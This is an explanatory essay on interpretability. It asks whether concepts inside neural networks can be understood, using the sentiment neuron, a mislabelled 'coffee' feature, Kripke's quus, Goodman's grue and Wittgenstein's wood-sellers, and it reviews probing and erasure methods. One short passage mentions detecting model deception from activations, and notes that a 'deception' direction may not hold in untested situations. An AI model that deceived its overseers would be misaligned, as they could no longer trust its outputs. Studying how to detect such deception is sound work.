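# Whether AI internal concepts can be read as intelligible when they differ from human concepts

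## What is a concept inside an AI model?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Engineers choose a network's design and training data. Training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the finished network behaves, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for. Researchers often find a quantity inside the network that rises and falls with a category people already have a word for, such as dogs, the colour red or praise, and they name the quantity after the category. These names are sometimes wrong. When no human word fits, it is an open question whether people can understand the category at all.

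*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a well-known example, a network that OpenAI trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was small and of a design older than the transformers behind today's chatbots, with a single layer of 4,096 units, each holding one number that changed as the network processed the text. The training used no labels marking reviews as positive or negative. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the 4,096 numbers to sort reviews into positive and negative, and it relied on very few of them, mostly on one. On a standard set of IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on that one number sorted 92.30 per cent correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096. The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the researchers held its value at +1,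 the network generated favourable reviews, and at −1 it generated mostly complaints, with some cheerful sentences among them. In its announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI wrote that predicting characters had resulted in "discovering the concept of sentiment".

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) grant that "sentiment" is not a bad label for the neuron at first glance, but they think its category probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. They would rather write the word with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder of this. They argue that the researchers found "a machine concept that has some overlap with human concepts". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim ran no new experiment on the neuron and assume that humans and machines sort the world differently, so their argument by itself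 shows only that the label needs checking.

*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) reports two relevant tests of the sentiment neuron's network. In the first, adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in a standard collection of film-review sentences cut the accuracy of a classifier built on the network from 91.76 per cent to 52.17, little better than guessing. A person would not mistake a damning review for praise because of one stray word at the end. (Full-length IMDB reviews needed ten added words for a similar drop.) The classifier used all 4,096 numbers from the end of the text, so the test does not show that the sentiment neuron alone was at fault, and a classifier that used averages over the whole text lost little accuracy. In the second test, removing the neuron from the classifier's inputs lowered accuracy by less than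 one percentage point on three datasets and raised it slightly on a fourth. Other units evidently also held plenty of information about sentiment, and the sentiment neuron was one good indicator among several.

### Activations and directions

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. The network computes them in layers, each using the numbers from the layer before it. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, holds one number, and the activations of one layer together form a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Real layers have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show how researchers read them.

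Suppose that a glowing review produces the activations (3, 1, 2) in a layer of three neurons, and a complaint produces (−1, −2, 2). The third neuron has the same activation for both texts, but the first differs, so a researcher could tell them apart by watching it alone. A category may be spread across several neurons, though, and combining them may then give a better measure. A direction is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that specifies how much weight each gets. One example is (0.8, 0.6, 0). We measure how far an activation vector points along this direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The glowing review scores 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 = 3, and the complaint scores −2. Mathematicians call this a projection. Measuring a single neuron is the special case in which the direction has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

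Researchers can also use directions to intervene on a model, which means changing its activations on purpose to see whether the output changes as an interpretation predicts. Five times the direction above is (4, 3, 0). Subtracting that from the activations of the glowing review gives (−1, −2, 2), the activations of the complaint. If the rest of the network receives input only from this layer, it will now produce the output for the complaint. OpenAI's researchers intervened on a single neuron when they held the sentiment unit at a fixed value.

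The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, from a weak form, in which only some concepts are represented as directions. They cite successful classifiers and interventions in support of the weak form and list counterexamples to the strong one. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, which is enough reason for researchers to usually look for concepts as directions.

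### Vehicle and content

The arithmetic does not show what the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) represents. It might represent praise, exclamation marks, or the short sentences that happy customers tend to write.

Philosophers of mind have two terms for this gap, which the philosopher Williams recommended to AI researchers in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). The vehicle of a representation is the part of the system that does the representing, and the content is what the vehicle stands for. On a map, the inked lines are the vehicle and the coast is the content. In OpenAI's network, the vehicle is the value of one unit, which anyone with a copy of the model can read to several decimal places. The content is some property of reviews, and Hewitt and colleagues have doubts only about the content.

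The field's favourite word, "feature", is used both for the vehicle (the thing inside the network that represents) and for the content (what it represents). Williams collected examples from an influential 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues. The paper describes features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but it also describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", which belong to the dog. Later work still uses the word in both senses. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, while Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in the space of activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says the word may refer to individual neurons, directions or components of circuits (subnetworks that account for a particular behaviour), among other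 things.

Using "feature" for both the vehicle and what it represents hides a step in the reasoning. Someone who reports a "sentiment feature" claims that a certain direction affects the output and also that this direction represents sentiment. An experiment can establish the first claim but may leave the second open. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) treats what a model represents and how it represents it as separate research questions. It is safest to use "feature" only for the vehicle, a candidate unit inside the model, usually a direction, that remains a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

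A concept of a model is a way of sorting inputs that the model represents internally and uses to produce its output. This excludes information that a network carries but does not use. The definition does not require the concept to have a name in human language. Barez and colleagues likewise define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. They add that most research has studied concepts people readily understand, and that the others remain underexplored. Their own survey also leans towards concepts people understand, since it introduces features as representations of human-interpretable concepts even though its definition allows for others.

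### Extension and rule

One can describe a concept by the set of cases it covers, which logicians call its extension, or by the rule that decides which cases those are. Different rules can have the same extension. In ordinary geometry, "triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" cover the same triangles. More often, two rules agree on the cases people have checked but differ on others.

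*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature with an apparently wrong label in Llama 3.1, a language model that anyone can download. A second network had extracted features from the model's activations, and another language model had labelled each feature using samples of text on which it was active. One feature was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee". The researchers gave Llama 3.1 the opening of a sentence in which five people at a funeral lower something. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when the researchers suppressed the feature, it used other words, such as "casket". Ronge and colleagues infer that the feature responds to the letters "coff" and has no particular connection with the drink.

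In text about cafés, the rules "refers to coffee" and "contains 'coff'" pick out many of the same words, so a labeller who sees only such text has little chance of telling them apart. The word "coffin" would separate them, because it fits only the second rule. Another feature in the study had a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it was also active on the exposure of a photograph. Other labels held up well, including one for a different coffee feature that was also active on German and Japanese text. These cases show that a plausible label can fail, but Ronge and colleagues picked them by hand, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

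### What humans conceive and what machines conceive

According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Been Kim, one of Hewitt's co-authors, told a machine-learning conference that humans and machines each have a space of things they can represent, and that the two spaces overlap but many things lie in only one. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses H for the set of human concepts, along with the knowledge and abilities that rest on them, and M for the machine equivalent. M∩H is what both have, H−M is what only humans have, and M−H is what only machines have.

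The usual examples come from board games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations, which is evidence of a sizeable overlap between its concepts and ours. The usual example for M−H is a Go move that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of their second game astonished both Lee and the commentators. A surprising move is not itself a concept, though, and Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo may have had some general pattern behind it that nobody yet understands.

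This picture is too simple because it places each concept either inside or outside a set, while the sentiment neuron's category matches the human one on most reviews but not all. If a shared concept must match perfectly, this category belongs in M−H, along with many others. Hewitt and colleagues lean toward this standard, since they expect careful inspection to reveal differences even between concepts that look shared. Under a looser standard that requires agreement only on everyday cases, M∩H contains many concepts. The size of the overlap depends on how close a match we require, which depends on what the label is for.

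### Unfamiliar and unintelligible

H contains the concepts that people have now. M−H contains the machine-only concepts, which a machine uses and people currently don't, including some that people could learn in an afternoon. A larger set around H contains every concept that people could come to understand with enough examples, explanation and practice. A machine-only concept is learnable if it is in this larger set and alien if it is not. By this definition no alien concept is learnable, so Hewitt and colleagues are using the word more loosely when they call AlphaZero's chess concepts "alien, but learnable".

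A concept is unfamiliar if nobody has it yet, but unintelligible only if nobody could have it. People easily mistake evidence that a concept is unfamiliar for evidence that it is unintelligible. If no dictionary word matches a feature, or a move baffles experts, that shows only unfamiliarity. Concepts from other human languages can be unfamiliar in the same way. English has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid* (warmth and cosiness in company) or the Korean *jeong* (an affection that only time produces), two examples from Hewitt and colleagues, but English speakers can learn both concepts. Similarly, hardly anybody has ever had a use for the rule "contains coff", yet everyone understands it on hearing it once.

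Some people also seem able to learn machine-only concepts in chess. Schut and colleagues showed four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, examples of concepts extracted from AlphaZero, and the results suggest that the players got better at finding the program's moves. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes the knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". But these players were about the best students one could find, and a club player may not be able to grasp what a world champion can. A failure would have been weaker evidence than this success, because even a good student can fail to learn from badly chosen examples. Showing that no human could learn a concept would require ruling out every learner and every way of teaching, and whether any such concepts exist is still a matter of conjecture.

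Hewitt and colleagues, who want to coin new words for machine concepts, acknowledge that people may be able to refer to a thing without knowing what it is. A more demanding test of understanding than having a name for a concept is whether a person who has the name can predict which new cases the model will sort under it.

Interpretability researchers hope to detect deception, for example, from a model's activations, even in situations nobody has tested. A direction labeled "deception" is useful for this only if the label describes the rule the model follows, or one that gives the same results wherever the model is used. A label that fits only the examples used to write it can be easy to understand and still fail to predict what the model will do in other situations.

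## Does the model share our rule, or do we misread a different one?

Suppose a researcher checks one direction in a language model against a thousand film reviews. Its value is high for every favourable review and low for every unfavourable one, so the researcher labels it "sentiment". Three different situations would produce this result.

If the model sorts reviews by the same rule people use, we should expect its answers to match ours on new cases too, such as restaurant reviews or angry letters, apart from occasional mistakes.

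On the consistent-but-misunderstood account, the model reliably applies a different rule that agrees with ours on those thousand reviews. It might respond to words that enthusiastic people often use. We should then expect a pattern of disagreements on new cases. If a complaint quotes a gushing advertisement, the model will classify it as praise, and it will do the same with similar complaints. Anyone who identifies the pattern can predict where the model will deviate from the label, as with the "coffee" feature that responded to the letters "coff".

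The model may also have no stable rule. A network that makes no random choices always gives the same output for the same input, so it trivially follows the rule given by the complete list of its inputs and outputs. A stable rule has to be much shorter than that list and still predict cases that nobody used in finding it. If there is no such rule, each correction to the label accounts for the disagreements found so far and then fails on the next batch. Tripodi (2013), in *Wittgenstein*, collects imaginary cases from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, including one close to this, in which people accept the result of a calculation today and want a different one tomorrow. Even they might have a stable rule that takes the date into account, so failing to find a rule is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

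### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke compared addition with a rule he called quaddition, or "quus". They are the best-known pair of rules that agree on every case so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines x quus y as x plus y when both numbers are below 57, and as 5 otherwise. The two rules give the same answer for all 3,249 pairs (57 × 57) of whole numbers from 0 to 56. They differ for 68 and 57, because 68 plus 57 is 125 and 68 quus 57 is 5.

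Kripke imagined someone who adds 68 and 57, larger numbers than they have ever added before, and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that this person always used "plus" to mean quus, a rule that matches addition for smaller numbers but gives 5 here, and so should answer 5 to stay consistent. Kripke called the suggestion wild, but thought that some fact about the person must make it false. Such a fact is hard to find. The person's past answers fit both rules. Reciting an instruction for adding doesn't help, because its words can be reinterpreted in the same way. The sceptic even allows the person perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour, so the problem isn't a lack of evidence. The sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke found that conclusion intolerable and suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a way of talking about meaning that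 doesn't depend on such facts.

We can at least test a model. If it answers 125 when given 68 + 57, it isn't computing quus. But the sceptic can raise the threshold from 57 to a number larger than any in the test, and can raise it again after the next test. There are infinitely many such rules, and each test eliminates only some of them. Researchers therefore need a reason to take some rules more seriously than others when deciding which to test.

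### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, but the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well, which implies that they will be blue.

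Goodman called a predicate projectible if the cases we have observed support extending it to cases we haven't. "Green" is projectible and "grue" isn't, and the problem is to say why. It isn't enough to say that "grue" is contrived and has a date in its definition, because which rule looks simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Goodman showed this with another word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, bleen otherwise", and would see our word as the contrived one.

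Goodman's solution was entrenchment. Roughly, a predicate is projectible if people have often used it, or others that cover the same things, to make predictions. People have long made predictions with "green" but not with "grue." This describes our habits well, and it gives us reason to expect that other people share our rule. It gives us much less reason to expect that a language model does, because the model has a different history. Models take in text as fragments of words, so a rule about the letters "coff," which a person would hardly ever consider, may come as readily to a model as a rule about a drink.

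Engineers detect one rule that resembles "grue" by testing a network on examples they kept out of training. A network that has memorised its training examples treats them differently from everything else, much as "grue" separates examined from unexamined emeralds. But the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a rule that fits the training examples only by coincidence will often fit the test examples too.

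### The wood-sellers

Quus and grue are easy to define, but nobody really follows them. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines a community of wood-sellers who appear to follow a different rule from ours, and philosophers disagree about whether we can understand them. The wood-sellers pile timber to various heights and charge by the area of ground each pile covers. A pile that covers 4 square feet and stands 1 foot high therefore costs more than one that covers 3 square feet and stands 2 feet high, even though its volume is 4 cubic feet rather than 6. The wood-sellers justify the higher price by saying that anyone who buys more timber must pay more.

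Wittgenstein imagined people who price wood by the area a pile covers, whatever its height. He suggested taking a pile that they consider small and spreading out the logs. This might convince them of their mistake, or they might reply that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. In that case, he thought, we should presumably say that they don't mean the same as we do by "a lot of wood".

*Wittgensteinian Wood-Sellers* contrasts an absolutist interpretation of the story, on which we cannot get beyond our own concepts, with a relativist one, on which the story shows that those concepts are parochial. According to *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, Barry Stroud argued in 1965 that the wood-sellers seem comprehensible at first but become less so the more we apply our own categories to them. If they mean by "more" what we mean, a man could buy as much wood as he could possibly lift,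 drop it, and find that he had just lifted more than he could possibly lift.

David Cerbone, who quotes this example in a chapter of Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000), agrees that there is a problem of intelligibility but objects to assuming that their "more" means what ours does. He retells the story with an invented word. A visitor hears the sellers call the pile with the larger base "plonk wood", and when someone spreads out a pile, they say that it is "now plonk wood". Nobody would translate "plonk" as "more" on this evidence. If they also say "plonk silver" when they hand over larger sums, it may mean something like "more valuable". Cerbone concludes that we have no grounds for saying that these people measure quantity badly, or even that they measure quantity at all. We don't know what they do with wood, or how they sell anything else.

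James Conant discusses a more extreme case. The logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought flatly contradict ours, and called this a new kind of madness. Conant argues that we only have the illusion of understanding this description, because nobody can contradict anything, or even make a judgment, without already relying on logic. Tripodi doubts that Wittgenstein invented his strange tribes to expose the same illusion. Wittgenstein complained that Frege never said what the madness would be like, which would be an odd complaint if no description could help. Tripodi suggests instead that the wood-sellers reject a proposition that only sounds like ours, because they use "a larger amount" to mean a larger area, which we can easily conceive of.

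Tripodi's suggestion makes the rule intelligible, since anyone who has heard it could predict the price of any pile, but it does not explain why people would charge that way. In his 1939 lectures, Wittgenstein gave a possible history in which a king ordered everyone to measure only two dimensions and keep the height the same, and people later stopped worrying about the height. While all the piles had the same height, charging by area gave the same results as charging by volume.

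A network could end up in the same position. If every pile in its training data is 2 feet high, area predicts the price as well as volume does, so training would not correct a network that used area. The rule would look bizarre to anyone who saw the network price a tall, narrow pile, but they could explain it by looking at the training data.

Cerbone compares Wittgenstein with W. V. O. Quine, who argued that when foreigners appear to accept a contradiction, we have most likely mistranslated them. If we applied Cerbone's approach to every disagreement, treating each as a difference in meaning, a model could never be wrong about sentiment, because we would always conclude that it was correctly measuring something else. It is more reasonable to treat scattered disagreements as errors and ones that follow a consistent pattern as evidence against our translation. By that standard, Donnelly and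 Roegiest's test with the word "Wonderful" is a reason not to call what their classifier measured simply "sentiment".

### Can we read the rule off the mechanism?

We can inspect every number in a network, so we might hope to see which rule it follows. This often works with ordinary software. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a few lines of code that try dividing 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008, find no exact divisor and print that 5009 is prime. Being prime means having no such divisor, so the procedure explains why the output means what it does. They note that even here we assume a symbol in the code stands for division.

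A neural network has no such readable lines, but we can still use its weights (the numbers set by training) to settle questions that we can't settle from its answers. A small network might take two numbers, x and y, and output x + y − 10h, where h is the value of an extra unit that equals x − 56 when x is above 56 and zero otherwise. For all 3,249 pairs on which plus and quus agree, h is zero, so the network adds correctly. For 68 and 57, h is 12, and the output is 125 − 120 = 5.

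| x and y | Plus | Quus | The network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 and 57 | 117 | 5 | 77 |
| 3 and 68 | 71 | 5 | 71 |

The network gives the quus answer for 68 and 57, but it computes neither addition nor quus. A researcher who records activations only on small numbers will see a unit that stays at zero, and removing it will change none of the answers on those numbers. If training adjusts weights only in response to errors, training on small numbers won't correct the unit, because it never causes an error there. But anyone who reads the weights will find it at once. Reading the weights is far harder in a network with billions of them, and researchers may describe the same working parts as different algorithms. Still, what they find is evidence about cases that nobody has tried.

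Kripke could accept all this and say that it answers a different question. The mechanism determines what the network will output, and he was asking what makes an output correct. He argued mainly against the view that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum, much as a glass is disposed to break when struck.

One of Kripke's objections is that our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die, and one can define a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break at Alpha Centauri even though it would decay on the way, so perhaps a person is disposed to give sums that they will never reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian argued that the same glass could exist at Alpha Centauri, but the person would need something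 like a brain the size of the universe. With that brain they would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that isn't evidence of their talent for chess now. Similarly, even if a larger network would add longer numbers correctly, that is not a fact about the network we have. The objection matters less in practice, since people use a model on a limited range of inputs and need an interpretation that holds over that range.

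The objection from error is more troublesome. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that they are adding and have made a mistake, but if their dispositions settle what they mean, they mean addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren has proposed counting only the answers that people give under normal conditions, when they are not drunk or exhausted. Critics reply that someone who meant another function could still give the sum by mistake under those conditions, and that we can't rule this out without assuming that they mean addition. Kripke also objects, more generally, that a disposition concerns what people will answer, while the meaning of "plus" bears on what they ought to answer.

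The same difficulty arises for machines. Kripke pointed out that a real adding machine can handle only so many digits, and that its gears can slip or its wires melt. He thought that we need a standard to call this a malfunction, and that the designer's intentions supply it. But no designer intended any particular weight in a neural network to do anything. If the extra unit in the small network is a fault, that is because people wanted the network to add, not because of anything in the weights.

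Inspecting a mechanism can therefore show whether a label predicts what a model does, but not whether departures from the label are errors. For many purposes, only the prediction matters. The descriptions "adds, but always forgets to carry" and "correctly computes addition without carrying" predict the same answers.

Kripke argued that simplicity can't justify saying that someone means addition rather than quus. Simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but his sceptic doubts that there is any fact to have hypotheses about. People also don't work out what they mean by finding the simplest explanation of their past answers. Outsiders studying a model do have to infer its rule, and they can reasonably test simple candidates first. But the simplest rule that fits the small network's first 3,249 answers is addition, which is not the rule the network follows.

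### Natural properties and biological functions

David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words we have for them, because the things that share them are alike. Quadding is less natural than adding, or "worse by a disjunction" as he put it, because it means switching to something different when the numbers get big. On his view, a person whose usage fits both rules means the more natural one. This also answers Goodman's trick with "bleen", since the ranking doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary.

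Boghossian could see no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties such as green and functions such as addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Lewis's view makes it hard to explain why people generally have authority over what they mean, though that worry hardly arises for a direction in a network's activations. For a network, the limitation is that naturalness can only be used to choose between rules that fit everything the network is disposed to do. A network that outputs 5 for 68 and 57 isn't adding, however natural addition may be. Even when two rules both fit, it can be hard to tell which is more natural. Coffee may be a more natural kind of thing than the letters "coff", but referring to coffee is a much more complicated property of a word than containing those four letters.

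Ruth Millikan instead appealed to biological function. Her 1990 paper discusses male hoverflies, which intercept passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. An invented "quoverfly" rule could fit every turn hoverflies have ever made and differ from the ordinary rule only for a movement that has never occurred. Millikan argued that the fly's biological purpose is to follow the ordinary rule, because following it explains how the fly's ancestors found mates and left descendants. This purpose supplies a standard of correctness that dispositions alone could not, so a fly that turns the wrong way has made a mistake even if it was disposed to turn that way.

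Networks have no ancestors, but training selects the changes to their weights that reduce error, so perhaps the function of a direction is whatever it did to reduce error during training. The network that learned to price wood from piles of equal height got its prices right because they matched the volume, so one could say that its function is to track volume. But it got them right by tracking area, so one could also say that its function is to track area. Philosophers have long argued over the same choice for frogs, which snap at any small dark moving thing and so may be detecting either flies or dark specks. Whichever function we assign to the network, it will misprice a tall pile. The function we assign determines whether an output counts as a mistake, but we need to know the network's dispositions to predict the mistake.

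### Meaning from history and surroundings

Millikan's theory is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Cappelen and Dever apply externalism to AI systems. In their example, Lucie applies for a mortgage, and the bank turns her down because a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes the score an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of ten layers with 128 neurons each and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't answer her question. When she points to a neuron in the middle with the value 13,483, the bank says that number means nothing by itself.

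Cappelen and Dever think the bank is wrong to look for the score's meaning inside the system. Nobody could discover what makes a dollar bill valuable by studying its threads and molecules, because its value depends on what people do with it. Similarly, SmartCredit's score is about credit risk because its designers trained the system on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and because banks use it as a credit score. Cappelen and Dever reject the inference from an unreadable mechanism to "wildly alien contents", since human brains are unreadable too and we still attribute ordinary meanings to people.

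Cappelen and Dever do not think that existing externalist theories will work for AI without changes, because philosophers designed them around human beings. On one such theory, a person's visual experience represents a snake because recognising snakes gave the person's ancestors an advantage, but an AI system such as SmartCredit did not evolve. In Kripke's theory of names, parents name a baby and the name passes from speaker to speaker, so people can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing very little about him. Cappelen and Dever want to keep the general pattern of these theories and drop the details peculiar to humans. They admit that dropping too much would leave a nearly empty theory, such as one on which content depends on some relation or other to the environment. Where there is a choice, they recommend the theory that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge.

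Suppose that postcode was a good guide to risk in past cases and that SmartCredit relies on it heavily. Then Lucie's neighbourhood changes, and the scores for it become inaccurate. On Cappelen and Dever's view, the scores are still about credit risk and are mistaken, which is what Lucie would want to say in a complaint. But someone predicting the next score would do better to treat it as a postcode score. Both descriptions can be right, because the first gives the standard for judging the output and the second gives the rule that produces it. So we can't infer that the network follows our rule for credit risk just because its scores are about credit risk.

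Externalism also helps less with a network's internal states. SmartCredit's output is based on human scores, and a bank acts on it, but neither is true of the neuron with the value 13,483. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that internal states are a harder case and start with outputs. OpenAI's sentiment neuron is a real example. It arose without any sentiment labels, and nobody used its value until researchers found it, so there was no established practice of treating it as a measure of sentiment. If we should interpret it in whatever way gives us the most knowledge, the best label is probably the one that best predicts its value on new text, whether or not that label is a human word.

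In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment* (2024), José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya draw on Wittgenstein for practical advice about alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. They argue that developers should assemble training data and write fixed restrictions for models based on what leads people to follow rules in the same way. For the network that prices wood, this might mean adding piles of many heights, including ones that people find hard to judge. That would eliminate the rule about area, but other rules would still fit all the new examples. People share more than examples, because they also carry, stack and burn wood, and they would soon notice if a pile that cost more gave less heat. A network that learns only from prices never gets that kind of correction.

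## What does a probe show when it finds a human concept?

Researchers usually check whether a model has a particular human concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a human label from the model's activations. The classifier that OpenAI's researchers fitted to their network's 4,096 numbers was a probe for sentiment. When a probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the label. The model still may not use that information, or may sort cases by a different rule that usually agrees with the label.

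### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model represents the truth of statements. They collect a thousand statements, label each one true or false, run them all through the model and store the layer's activations. The model itself doesn't change. The researcher sets some of the statements aside for testing and uses the rest to fit a weight vector w, with one number per neuron, and a single extra number b. For a statement with activations h, the probe estimates the probability that it is true as

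p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term w · h is the projection described earlier. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) as w and b set to 0, the glowing review that scored 3 has a 95 per cent probability of being positive, and the complaint that scored −2 has a 12 per cent probability.

The researcher fits the probe by adjusting w and b until p is as close as possible to 1 for the true training statements and to 0 for the false ones. They then count how often the probe is right about the statements set aside, treating any p above 0.5 as "true". If half of those statements are true, guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. This probe is linear because it adds up the activations with fixed weights. Non-linear probes are small neural networks that can combine activations in more complicated ways.

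### What the probe learns by itself

A layer with thousands of neurons gives a probe so many inputs that the probe may learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with the language model ELMo. The probes predicted each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

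| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on meaningless ones its selectivity. The large non-linear probe learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. A smaller probe was much worse at memorising the meaningless tags but scored almost as well on the real ones. Barez and colleagues still describe control tasks like this one as a baseline for judging probes.

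A probe may also score well because the answer is obvious from the input text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each probe with a "floor", the score a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input without using the model. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat, with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg's classifier reached 92 to 98 per cent using only short sequences of words and characters from the conversations, which were role-plays that made these attributes obvious. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether the chatbot represents these attributes.

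### Does the model use the information?

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by erasing it. To delete a direction of length 1 from an activation vector, they multiply the direction by the vector's projection along it and subtract the result from the vector. The glowing review had activations (3, 1, 2) and a projection of 3 along (0.8, 0.6, 0), so deleting this direction leaves (0.6, −0.8, 2). The complaint had activations (−1, −2, 2) and a projection of −2, so it also becomes (0.6, −0.8, 2). The rest of the network then receives the same activations from this layer for both texts.

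In a larger layer, directions other than the ones a probe finds usually carry the same information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore deleted one probe's directions, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label. It then measured how well the language model BERT could still predict words. Because any deletion can make predictions worse, it also deleted equal numbers of random directions for comparison.

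Their probes could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while random deletions lowered it only to 89.7. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no clear relation to how much erasure lowered BERT's accuracy. In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The researchers suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last layer, where the deletions were made.

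Erasing a concept can remove other information too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and had to delete 765 directions to erase detailed parts of speech. BERT's accuracy fell to 14.6 per cent, but deleting the same number of random directions reduced it to 4.9 per cent, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. A more precise method, which deletes only the directions that separate the average activations of each class, needed 45 deletions. Accuracy then fell to 65.4 per cent, compared with 93.9 per cent after 45 random deletions. BERT appears to use parts of speech, though it depends on them less than the cruder method suggested.

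Erasure can also remove too little. Researchers often delete a single direction and, if nothing changes, conclude that the model doesn't need the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can be wrong, using a layer of two neurons whose values always match. Deleting the first neuron stops a probe that reads it from working, but a new probe can read the second perfectly. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s, new probes regained the original accuracy after single deletions. After many deletions, the models usually lost most of their ability. In one exception, a new linear probe scored 51.4 per cent after 23 deletions, close to guessing, but the model still solved the task. The information may have survived in a form that linear probes can't read.

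### Human concepts in AlphaZero

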